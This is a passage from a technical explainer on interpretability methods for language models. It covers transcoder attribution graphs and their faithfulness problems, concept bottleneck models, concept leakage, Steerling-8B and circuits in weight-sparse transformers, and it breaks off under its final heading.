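where z_s is the strength of s and w is a weight that doesn't depend on the other features. If s has a strength of 2 and the weight is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. All such contributions add up to t's total input, before the threshold.

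After step 3, the local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the source model, but this match is guaranteed by construction. If the transcoder always returned zero, the match would still be exact, because the error terms would then contain the whole output of every feedforward block.

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Some features detect the last digit of each number and lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the size of the sum, and the two combine to give 95. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The path for the last digit weakened, the path for size hardly changed and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But reversing the features for 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to 6.

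### How much of the answer the graph explains

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error terms, which have no explanation. Both ignore the signs of the contributions and rescale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens entirely through features. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

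In an invented graph, the output gets 80 per cent of its input from feature B and 20 per cent from an error term. B gets half of its input from feature A and half from another error term, and A gets all of its input from a token. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40. For completeness, the weights are 1 for the output, 0.8 for B and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for A, so the score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.73.

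Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone" ("Examiner interviews are available via").

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39 per cent of the influence on this answer starts at error terms, compared with 63 per cent with per-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders also scored better on average over a larger set of prompts. Deleting minor nodes reduces completeness somewhat. On another prompt, the default setting cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

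On some prompts, the graph explains almost nothing. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph also can't show why the model attended to a given word. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally".

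Both scores describe how influence flows inside the replacement model, so neither measures faithfulness to the original model. A transcoder with no reconstruction error would score 1 on both, even if it computed every output by a different mechanism from the original model's.

The interventions in step 6 test this more directly. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature in the source model. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small changes in the source model and the local replacement model. The resulting shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the two models diverged much more over several layers.

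The case studies are weaker evidence than they may seem. With attention fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct connection between two features, because the features' vectors determine that connection. Only the indirect effects, passed through the second feature to a third, are a test. Ameisen and colleagues also changed groups of features together, usually had to reverse them instead of setting them to zero, and reported the range of layers in which the effect was largest. They call this level of validation very coarse.

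### A layer that computes absolute values

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder gets the outputs right by the wrong method. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. With these data the transcoder learned almost exactly the right features, one for each neuron. Olah then made one data point appear repeatedly:

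p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …).

The layer treats p like any other input. Three neurons are active, and each handles one number. A faithful transcoder would therefore have three active features for p. But a single feature can do the same job if it responds only to inputs close to p and writes all three outputs at once. One such feature is

(y₁, y₂, y₃) = (1, 1, 1) × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2).

At p, the ReLU gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is correctly (1, 1, 1). The sparsity penalty is roughly the number of active features, so it falls from about 3 to about 1 on this input. When p made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a feature of this kind, and its ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they were inactive at p.

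The layer and the transcoder give different outputs near p. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature above returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because the sum is now 2.9. Each of the transcoder's outputs depends on all three inputs, while each of the layer's outputs depends on only one.

The effect occurs only with both a repeated data point and a sparsity penalty, and it grew with the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations. A source model may memorise some of these, and a transcoder should then have features for them, but the example shows that such features can also come from the transcoder's own training.

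### Matching the Jacobian

A layer's Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the layer and the memorising feature have these Jacobians:

| | Layer: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Feature: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

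Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖².

Here six entries differ by 1, so the extra loss at p is 6, although the outputs are identical. Computing the full Jacobians for a large model would take an enormous amount of compute. During training, we can instead multiply both Jacobians by a random vector v and compare the results, which gives the same loss on average, up to a constant factor.

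In the toy example, this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and warns that training could produce barely active features with large weights, which would correct the Jacobian with little increase in the sparsity penalty but would not correct the mechanism. A penalty closer to a count of active features makes this harder.

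Matching the network's Jacobian perfectly may also not be desirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian contains one strong pattern for the active concept and nine weak ones for the others. A transcoder that reproduced the weak patterns would copy side effects of superposition.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how well existing transcoders match the Jacobian of the feedforward block in real models. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that copied a single neuron. The remaining features reached about 0.05 on their own and were less likely to reappear when the transcoder was retrained with a different seed.

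Superposition may explain some of the shortfall, but a score of 0.05 suggests that most of the other features improve the reconstruction without matching the block's local computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes around each input, so the features might still predict the effects of larger interventions.

They also built a replacement model from the most active neurons in each block, with a trained linear correction. It matched the source model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, but reconstructed the blocks' outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use the correction, had found neurons worse on both measures. Transcoders still had an advantage for narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases, to which almost no neurons were dedicated.

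### Two steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders can diverge from the source model in a further way, because their features can bypass whole layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is +1 or −1. Its designers set the weights by hand, so they knew the mechanism. The first layer uses the same pair of hidden units as the XOR probe described earlier, once for each pair of inputs:

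e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The sum e + f is 1 if a and b differ, and g + h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If both pairs differ, i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. Otherwise i = 0.

The researchers trained transcoders on all sixteen possible inputs. Per-layer transcoders learned both steps. Given enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and four others handled cases in which a pair matched. All of them wrote directly to the second layer's output.

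A hand-written formula shows how one step can be enough. Take the feature

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3).

The feature gives 4 − 3 = 1 when a = +1, b = −1, c = +1 and d = −1. Changing any one input lowers the sum by 2, so the result is 0. Four such features, one for each true case, add up to i.

The transcoder's graph would therefore show the inputs determining the answer directly, with e, f, g and h as by-products. But in the network itself, i depends entirely on e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the layers prevents the network from computing the answer.

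### Why extra connections cost little

The sparsity penalty favors such shortcuts. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers. The penalty depends on the length of these vectors when concatenated, which is √N. With N separate features, one per layer, the lengths would add up to N. For nine layers, the length is 3 with one shared feature and 9 with separate features. The tanh function widens this gap because it barely rises once a feature is clearly active. A transcoder can therefore reduce the penalty by computing as much as possible in early features and letting them write to many later layers.

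When the Boolean network's output is true, a direct copy of its two steps needs three active features, one for each pair and one for the result, while the lookup table needs only one. But on the other twelve inputs, the trained transcoder had two or three active features, where a direct copy would need at most one. So the number of active features alone can't explain why training arrived at the lookup table in this example.

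The researchers suggest penalising the vector for each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is about N. They had not tested this. Another researcher tried it informally on Qwen 3 and found little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The researchers who proposed the penalty also suggest limiting each feature to a few nearby layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts.

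### Signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the same thing happens in language models, cross-layer transcoders should have more active features in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. The researchers trained both kinds on GPT-2 small with matched settings. The cross-layer transcoder's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. This is what the theory predicts, but it could also happen if the cross-layer transcoder were correctly merging features that persist through many layers.

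One comparison used attribution graphs of Gemma 2 2B from existing cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. With the cross-layer transcoder, almost all the direct contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers, while with the per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across layers. Different teams had trained the two sets, so some of the contrast may come from differences in training.

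The two kinds of graph also showed conflicting mechanisms by which Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with features for words related to selling. The cross-layer graph connected the answer mainly to features of individual words in the first layers, as if the model had memorised the text.

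The verb features passed several tests. They were active in 11 of 20 new passages containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control passages. Steering them in the negative direction changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph for the licence.

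This is good evidence that Gemma has some general mechanism for verb forms, but not that Gemma normally uses it to produce "sell" in this licence. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes its evidence from language models as preliminary and acknowledges that nobody knows the true circuit. Gemma may have memorised the phrase, in which case the per-layer transcoders would be adding steps that Gemma doesn't take.

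Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related pattern in cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They also call this result preliminary. A feature that correctly combined the computations of neurons in several layers might also not closely resemble any one of them.

Ameisen and colleagues anticipated the problem. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph left this out. They wrote that the simpler cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the source model if the features also strengthen each other over several layers there.

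### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the outputs are right?

When the Boolean experiment first appeared, one commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it causes wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the transcoder on values other than +1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, because two models can agree on every input and still work differently, like the two programs for adding whole numbers.

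It can be hard to find an input that reveals the difference between the hand-written one-step formula and the two-step network. They give the same answer for every combination of values between −1 and +1, including fractions, and differ only outside that range. For a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and returns i = 1, while the formula returns 0.

Intervening on the network can reveal how it differs from the one-step account, even on an ordinary input. For a = +1, b = −1, c = +1 and d = −1, both give 1. If a researcher sets e to zero between the layers, the network's answer changes to 0, because i = ReLU(1 − 1). The one-step account predicts no change, since it computes the answer directly from a, b, c and d. It is therefore adequate for predicting the network's answers to inputs in the usual range, but it would mislead someone who planned to edit the network, for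 example by removing the part that compares a with b.

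## Language models built around readable concepts

Training a model that people can read directly is one way to avoid explanations that show the wrong mechanism, like the transcoder's explanation of the Boolean network.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can never be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and people could use it instead. If an explanation is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust either the explanation or the model. Rudin concludes that people making decisions such as whether to grant bail should use models that need no separate explanation.

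One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to approximate a model that uses only age and criminal history. According to Rudin, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Anyone can check whether three rules use race, and fewer inputs leave less room for clerical mistakes. If 1 per cent of entries contain a typing error, a form with 130 entries has a 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73 per cent chance of containing at least one.

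The argument that a perfect explanation would replace the model applies only to explanations of the whole model. For example, a patching experiment may show that one direction carries the name of a city, and that claim can be entirely correct without replacing the model.

A more practical reply is that opaque models are already in use. Rudin's advice helps someone choosing a model, but an auditor may have to examine one that a company already sells. Post-hoc methods can also help to build and check readable models. Gao and colleagues suggest using them to stress-test such models, and describe CoCoMix, which trains a new language model to predict features from a sparse autoencoder along with the next token.

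### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her evidence comes mainly from structured data, such as tables whose columns are already meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them. She accepts that some applications may require an opaque model, but had not encountered such an application in high-stakes work.

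Words are harder to use as readable features than a defendant's age, which is meaningful before any model processes it. The word "bank", for example, means different things in different sentences. A language model so has to compute its own features, and it needs a great many of them to predict the next word. Rudin's results therefore don't settle whether readable language models can be as accurate as opaque ones.

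### From concept scores to an answer

In a concept bottleneck model, the design mentioned earlier that Koh and others introduced in 2020, one function φ turns the input x into named concept scores c, and a second, ψ, turns those scores into the answer y:

c = φ(x), y = ψ(c).

Training compares the scores with correct concept labels and the prediction with the correct answer. If ψ is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution is its score times its weight, as in this invented restaurant review:

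| Concept | Score | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing flavours | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Slow service | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Overpriced | 0.8 | −3 | −2.4 |

The total is −0.7, so the model labels the review as negative. Setting "overpriced" to zero raises the total to 1.7 and changes the label. ProtoSurE, the surrogate described earlier, produces a similar table, but editing its scores would not change the source model's answer.

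Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built text classifiers of this kind, called CB-LLMs, from pretrained language models:

1. Ask ChatGPT for a list of concepts typical of each class.
2. Score each training text for each concept by the similarity of their vectors in a sentence-embedding model.
3. Set a score to zero if it is negative, or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
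4. Add a concept layer to the language model and train both to reproduce these scores.
5. Train a weighted sum, with few non-zero weights, to predict the class from the concept layer's positive scores.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on SST2 (movie reviews), Yelp (restaurant and business reviews), AG News (news articles) and DBpedia (encyclopedia entries). The ordinary model is RoBERTa, which is also the starting point for the two CB-LLMs.

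| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without step 3 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| CB-LLM with step 3 | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With step 3, the readable model is about as accurate as the opaque one. Without it, the readable models lose between 0.9 and 5.0 percentage points. But step 3 uses the correct answer to rewrite the concept labels. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, a positive review that complains about the price gets a target of zero for "overpriced". The "overpriced" score therefore partly measures whether the reviewer liked the place. Sun and colleagues present the step as correcting errors in the similarity scores, and it may well correct some.

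Crowd workers rated how well the highest-scoring texts for each concept matched its name, and gave the models with step 3 an average of 4.12 out of 5. These ratings are good evidence about high scores, but they wouldn't reveal positive reviews that wrongly got a low score for "overpriced".

Sun and colleagues also deleted "overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79 per cent of these reviews said something was overpriced. In the other 564, either the judge missed the complaint or the score reflected something else.

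### A side channel for everything else

A short list of concepts can distinguish good reviews from bad ones, but it can't determine the next word of a sentence. For a version that writes text, based on Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues therefore added a second layer without named concepts. The logits are

z = W_c c + W_u u,

where c holds the concept scores and u the values from the unnamed layer, or side channel.

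Such a model could learn to put everything into u and ignore c. To discourage this, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the concept from u, while training the side channel to make that classifier give every concept the same probability. The classifier is a linear probe, so this step targets only information that a linear probe can extract. They discard the classifier after training.

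The concepts in these experiments were the classes of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for AG News. To steer the model, the experimenters set one concept to 100 and the rest to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check the text's topic or sentiment.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
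| Steering success, adversarial training | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success, no adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity, adversarial training | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, no adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Perplexity here measures how hard the generated text is for the original Llama 3 8B to predict. A value of 13 means that, on average, predicting each token is as hard as choosing among 13 equally likely ones. Sun and colleagues consider the differences unimportant because text that isn't fluent can score around 500. Still, perplexity on Yelp was nearly double the ordinary model's, and adversarial training alone nearly doubled it on SST2.

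Adversarial training clearly makes the concepts more effective as controls, but they still explain very little of the text. A reader can see that "sport" is active, while the choice of team, the grammar and the facts all depend on the side channel.

### When a score means more than its name

Concept leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that its name doesn't cover. In an invented example, a review is positive exactly when the service was good, and the model has two nearly synonymous concepts, "mentions price" and "mentions cost".

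| Mentions price? | Service | "Mentions price" score | "Mentions cost" score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Good | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Yes | Bad | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| No | Good | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| No | Bad | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Both scores are always correct when rounded to yes or no. If the four cases are equally common, the true answer to "Does the review mention the price?" is unrelated to the quality of the service. But an output layer with weights of 100 and −100 gives +5 for good service and −5 for bad, so it classifies every review correctly. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the verdict depended on price.

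The weights are accurate, because changing either score changes the output by exactly the amount they predict, but the scores' names are misleading. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness, which this model has, from semantic faithfulness, which it lacks. In the paper's example, a "sports" score also contains hidden information about gender.

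Concept bottlenecks can mislead in a similar way to over-expressive probes. With such a probe, a researcher may credit the source model with calculations that the probe did itself. In a bottleneck, the network that produces the concept scores can compute almost anything, and training encourages it to add any information to the scores that helps the output layer. The reader then attributes the effect of that information to the named concept. Both mistakes can occur even when accuracy on the named property is high.

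Leakage tests therefore compare the learned scores with the true concept values. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ its learned score and Y the answer. In the example, C holds 0 bits about the answer and the exact "mentions price" score holds 1. Scores can also leak information about one another.

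*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test for whether learned concept scores contain information beyond the concepts themselves. The test ranks the concepts by their correlation with the answer, then trains one linear classifier to predict the answer from the true values of the least relevant concepts and another to predict it from their learned scores. If the learned scores predict the answer better, they must contain extra information. The test repeats this comparison with more and more concepts and averages the gaps in performance.

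*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four kinds of image classifier. The first column shows how much more the learned scores reveal about the answer than the true values do, and the second shows how much more they reveal about each other.

| Model | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model, with a vector for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
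| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The experiment used a single random seed, so the small gap between the second and third models may not be reliable. The energy-based model's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts leak almost nothing, but they also don't explain the answer.

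Ordinary evaluation can miss leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) presents pairs of models with similar accuracy on both concepts and answers but different amounts of leakage. Measuring leakage also raises the problem of choosing a probe again, since some methods use a trained classifier to estimate the leaked information. In the example above, no single cut-off on the "mentions price" score separates good service from bad, but a decision tree can separate them by using several cut-offs. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of classifier affected how stable their measurements were, and that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable.

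### Codes, word senses and aligned weights

Some designs don't need a list of concepts in advance. Gao and colleagues describe codebook features, which replace each activation with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list, or codebook. Suppose the codebook contains (3, 1) and (0, 4), and the model can use only one entry at a time. An activation of (2.9, 1.2) becomes (3, 1), and later layers receive only that vector. A researcher can then compare the inputs that select each entry to find what they have in common. This approach avoids hand labelling, but some entries may have no clear meaning.

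Backpack language models give every word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, which can come to represent different senses. The output is

y = Unembed(Σ αᵢ vᵢ),

where the vᵢ are sense vectors of the words in the context and the αᵢ are weights that are never negative. "Bank" might have one vector that favours words about money and another that favours words about rivers. Because the vectors are fixed, editing one has a predictable effect wherever the model uses it. The attention network that chooses the weights is still opaque, and a sum may be too simple when senses interact.

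B-cos language models start from a pretrained model and change how its layers compute weighted sums. For an input x and a weight vector of length 1, an ordinary unit computes ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. A B-cos unit computes

‖x‖ |cos θ|^B × sign(cos θ).

If ‖x‖ = 5 and B = 2, a cosine of 0.8 gives 3.2 instead of 4, while a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.05 instead of 0.5. Poorly aligned weights therefore contribute much less, and further training adapts the model to the change. For any one input, the network's computation reduces to a weighted sum, which shows how much each part of the input contributed but not which concepts the network computed in between.

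### Steerling-8B

The AI company Guide Labs released Steerling, a concept-based model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls Steerling the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its context, to concepts and to its training data. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in blocks of masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right.

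The technical report by Madsen and colleagues describes how an automated system labelled the training text with 33,732 concepts. At each position, the model splits its final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for about three times as many unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. Every logit likewise splits into contributions from k, u and ε.

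This split is exact only because ε is defined as h − k − u. The parts would add up to h even if the concept scores were random, much as error terms guarantee an exact match in an attribution graph. Madsen and colleagues discourage reliance on ε by randomly dropping it during training. They also tried removing it entirely, but the model lost too much capability, so they kept it. Another company post, Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, says the design forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. The technical report doesn't support this claim and disclaims full transparency.

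The report's measure of how much the concepts contribute to a token's logit is

(|k part| + |u part|) / (|k part| + |u part| + |ε part|),

and it averages 0.876 for Steerling. The figure counts unlabelled concepts. If the three parts were 1, 6 and 1, it would be 7/8 = 0.875, although the named concepts supplied only an eighth of the total.

Early in training, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's concept scores with the true labels, which limits leakage. They phased this out in the last stage so that the model would learn to work with its own scores. Their four interpretability metrics measure how well the model detects concepts, whether k and u overlap, the contribution described above, and whether each concept's vector favours words that fit its name. None compares the information in a score with that in the true label, so leakage could go unnoticed.

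They also compared steering with simply naming and describing the concept in a prompt. A language model judged the results from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Adding the vector, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

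Adding the vector brought out the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but made the text worse. Before the further training, which partly trained the model to respond to added vectors, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. The prompt result also comes from the model before that training, so the comparison in the last row is not strict.

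Steerling retrieves passages from its training data that resemble its output, but Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim these passages influenced the output.

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without concepts to estimate how much the concepts affect loss. A web summary, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), reports that loss falls at the same rate in both kinds of model as computing power grows, with a small constant gap between them. But in the technical report, the loss of the diffusion models falls in proportion to C^−0.053 without concepts and C^−0.072 with them, where C is the amount of computation. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to the fixed size of the concept list, which takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with 10 million but 4 per cent in Steerling. This makes the smallest concept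 models unusually inefficient, so their results don't reliably predict how concepts affect loss at 8 billion parameters.

The full-size Steerling model averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B and 61.8 for LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model. Those two models came from other developers, and each used about twice as much computation as Steerling. Steerling's lead over Llama 2 comes mostly from a test of school mathematics (44.4 against 13.1), and Llama 2 did better on three of the other tests. The models had different training data, so these scores can't isolate the concepts' effect on performance.

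All of these measurements come from Guide Labs. A LessWrong post about *Steerling-8B* argues that training the scores to match concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The post doesn't test this, but the concern is reasonable. Because the three parts always add up to h, the earlier layers could determine the answer and the named scores could merely label it.

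The table compares the designs. A dash means that Gao and colleagues, the source for the last three rows, give no figure.

| Design | Readable part | Opaque part | Largest size tested | Measured capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM classifier | Concept scores and output weights | The network that computes the scores | 2 billion (Gemma 2) | With RoBERTa, 0.9 to 5.0 points of accuracy; at most 0.6 if the correct class is used to rewrite concept labels |
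| CB-LLM text generator | 2 to 14 concept scores and their output weights | The underlying network and the side channel | 8 billion (Llama 3) | Perplexity 0.9 to 2.0 times that of the ordinary model |
| Steerling-8B | Named concepts' contributions to each token | The underlying network, unlabelled concepts and remainder | 8 billion | Not isolated at full size; 51.6% on benchmarks, against 48.2% to 67.3% for models trained with 2 to 16 times the computation |
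| Codebook features | Which codebook entries are active | How the layers compute and combine them | Relatively small models | – |
| Backpack | Sense vectors and their weights | The network that chooses the weights | – | – |
| B-cos | Each input token's contribution | The meaning of the steps in between | – | – |

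## Weight-sparse transformers and their use as surrogates

Concept-based designs name the information a model uses, but an ordinary network still computes the concept scores. Another way to make a model readable is to leave its features unnamed and give each one very few connections, so a researcher can follow a computation weight by weight.

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, and each neuron reads from every coordinate of the residual stream. In a weight-sparse transformer, almost all the weights are exactly zero. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead limit how many features are active at once. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, released in November 2025, describes training such transformers on Python code and extracting small circuits from them. It also describes early attempts to use a sparse model as a surrogate for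 a dense one.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of the OpenAI models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, which the researchers call channels. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the others to zero.

The number of nonzero weights falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

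A weight that is zero can become nonzero again during training. In an invented example, a neuron is allowed only two nonzero weights out of four, and its weights are (0.90, −0.02, 0, 0). An update changes them to (0.89, −0.01, 0, 0.03). The fourth weight is now larger in magnitude than the second, so the second is set to zero, leaving (0.89, 0, 0, 0.03). Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

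The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. They leave one part of the model dense, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current token. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

### Pruning to a circuit

Even a very sparse model contains too many connections to read at once. The researchers therefore wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and looked for the part of the model that performs each one. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

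The units they keep or remove are called nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a single residual channel at the point where a block reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning procedure gives each node a trainable number and keeps the node if that number is above zero. It fixes all other nodes at their average activation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training then minimises

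task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept),

where λ sets how strongly to favour small circuits. A final search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss. The same nodes have to work for every prompt in the task.

The circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average than those from dense models with the same pretraining loss. The researchers also checked each circuit by deleting it and leaving the rest of the model intact, which ruined performance on the task.

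### How the model closes a string

The smallest of the circuits that the researchers describe in detail has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model reads code in which a string begins with (" or (', each of which is one token, and has to choose the matching mark at the end. The circuit does this in four steps:

1. One residual channel responds to (" and another to ('.
2. In the first feedforward block, one neuron adds the two channels, which makes it a detector of either mark. A second neuron takes their difference, so it is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
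3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, which directs the last token's attention to the opening mark. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there.
4. The copied signal raises the score of the double or the single closing quote, depending on its sign.

The table counts the nodes and edges.

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading into it |
|---|---|---|
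| Channels that the feedforward block reads | 2 | 0 |
| Neurons | 2 | 4 |
| Channels that the neurons write to | 2 | 2 |
| The same channels, as the attention head reads them | 2 | 0 |
| Key, value and query | 3 | 2 |
| Output of the attention head | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The query has no incoming edge because it is the same for every prompt. In an invented example, if the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and each of nine other tokens a score of 0, the opening mark receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9) = 94 per cent of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94 respectively.

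The researchers tested the simplification of a constant query on the full range of training text. Fixing the query raised the loss by 0.000026, while deleting the head's output raised it by 0.000147. The query's slight variations therefore account for only a small part of what the head does elsewhere.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

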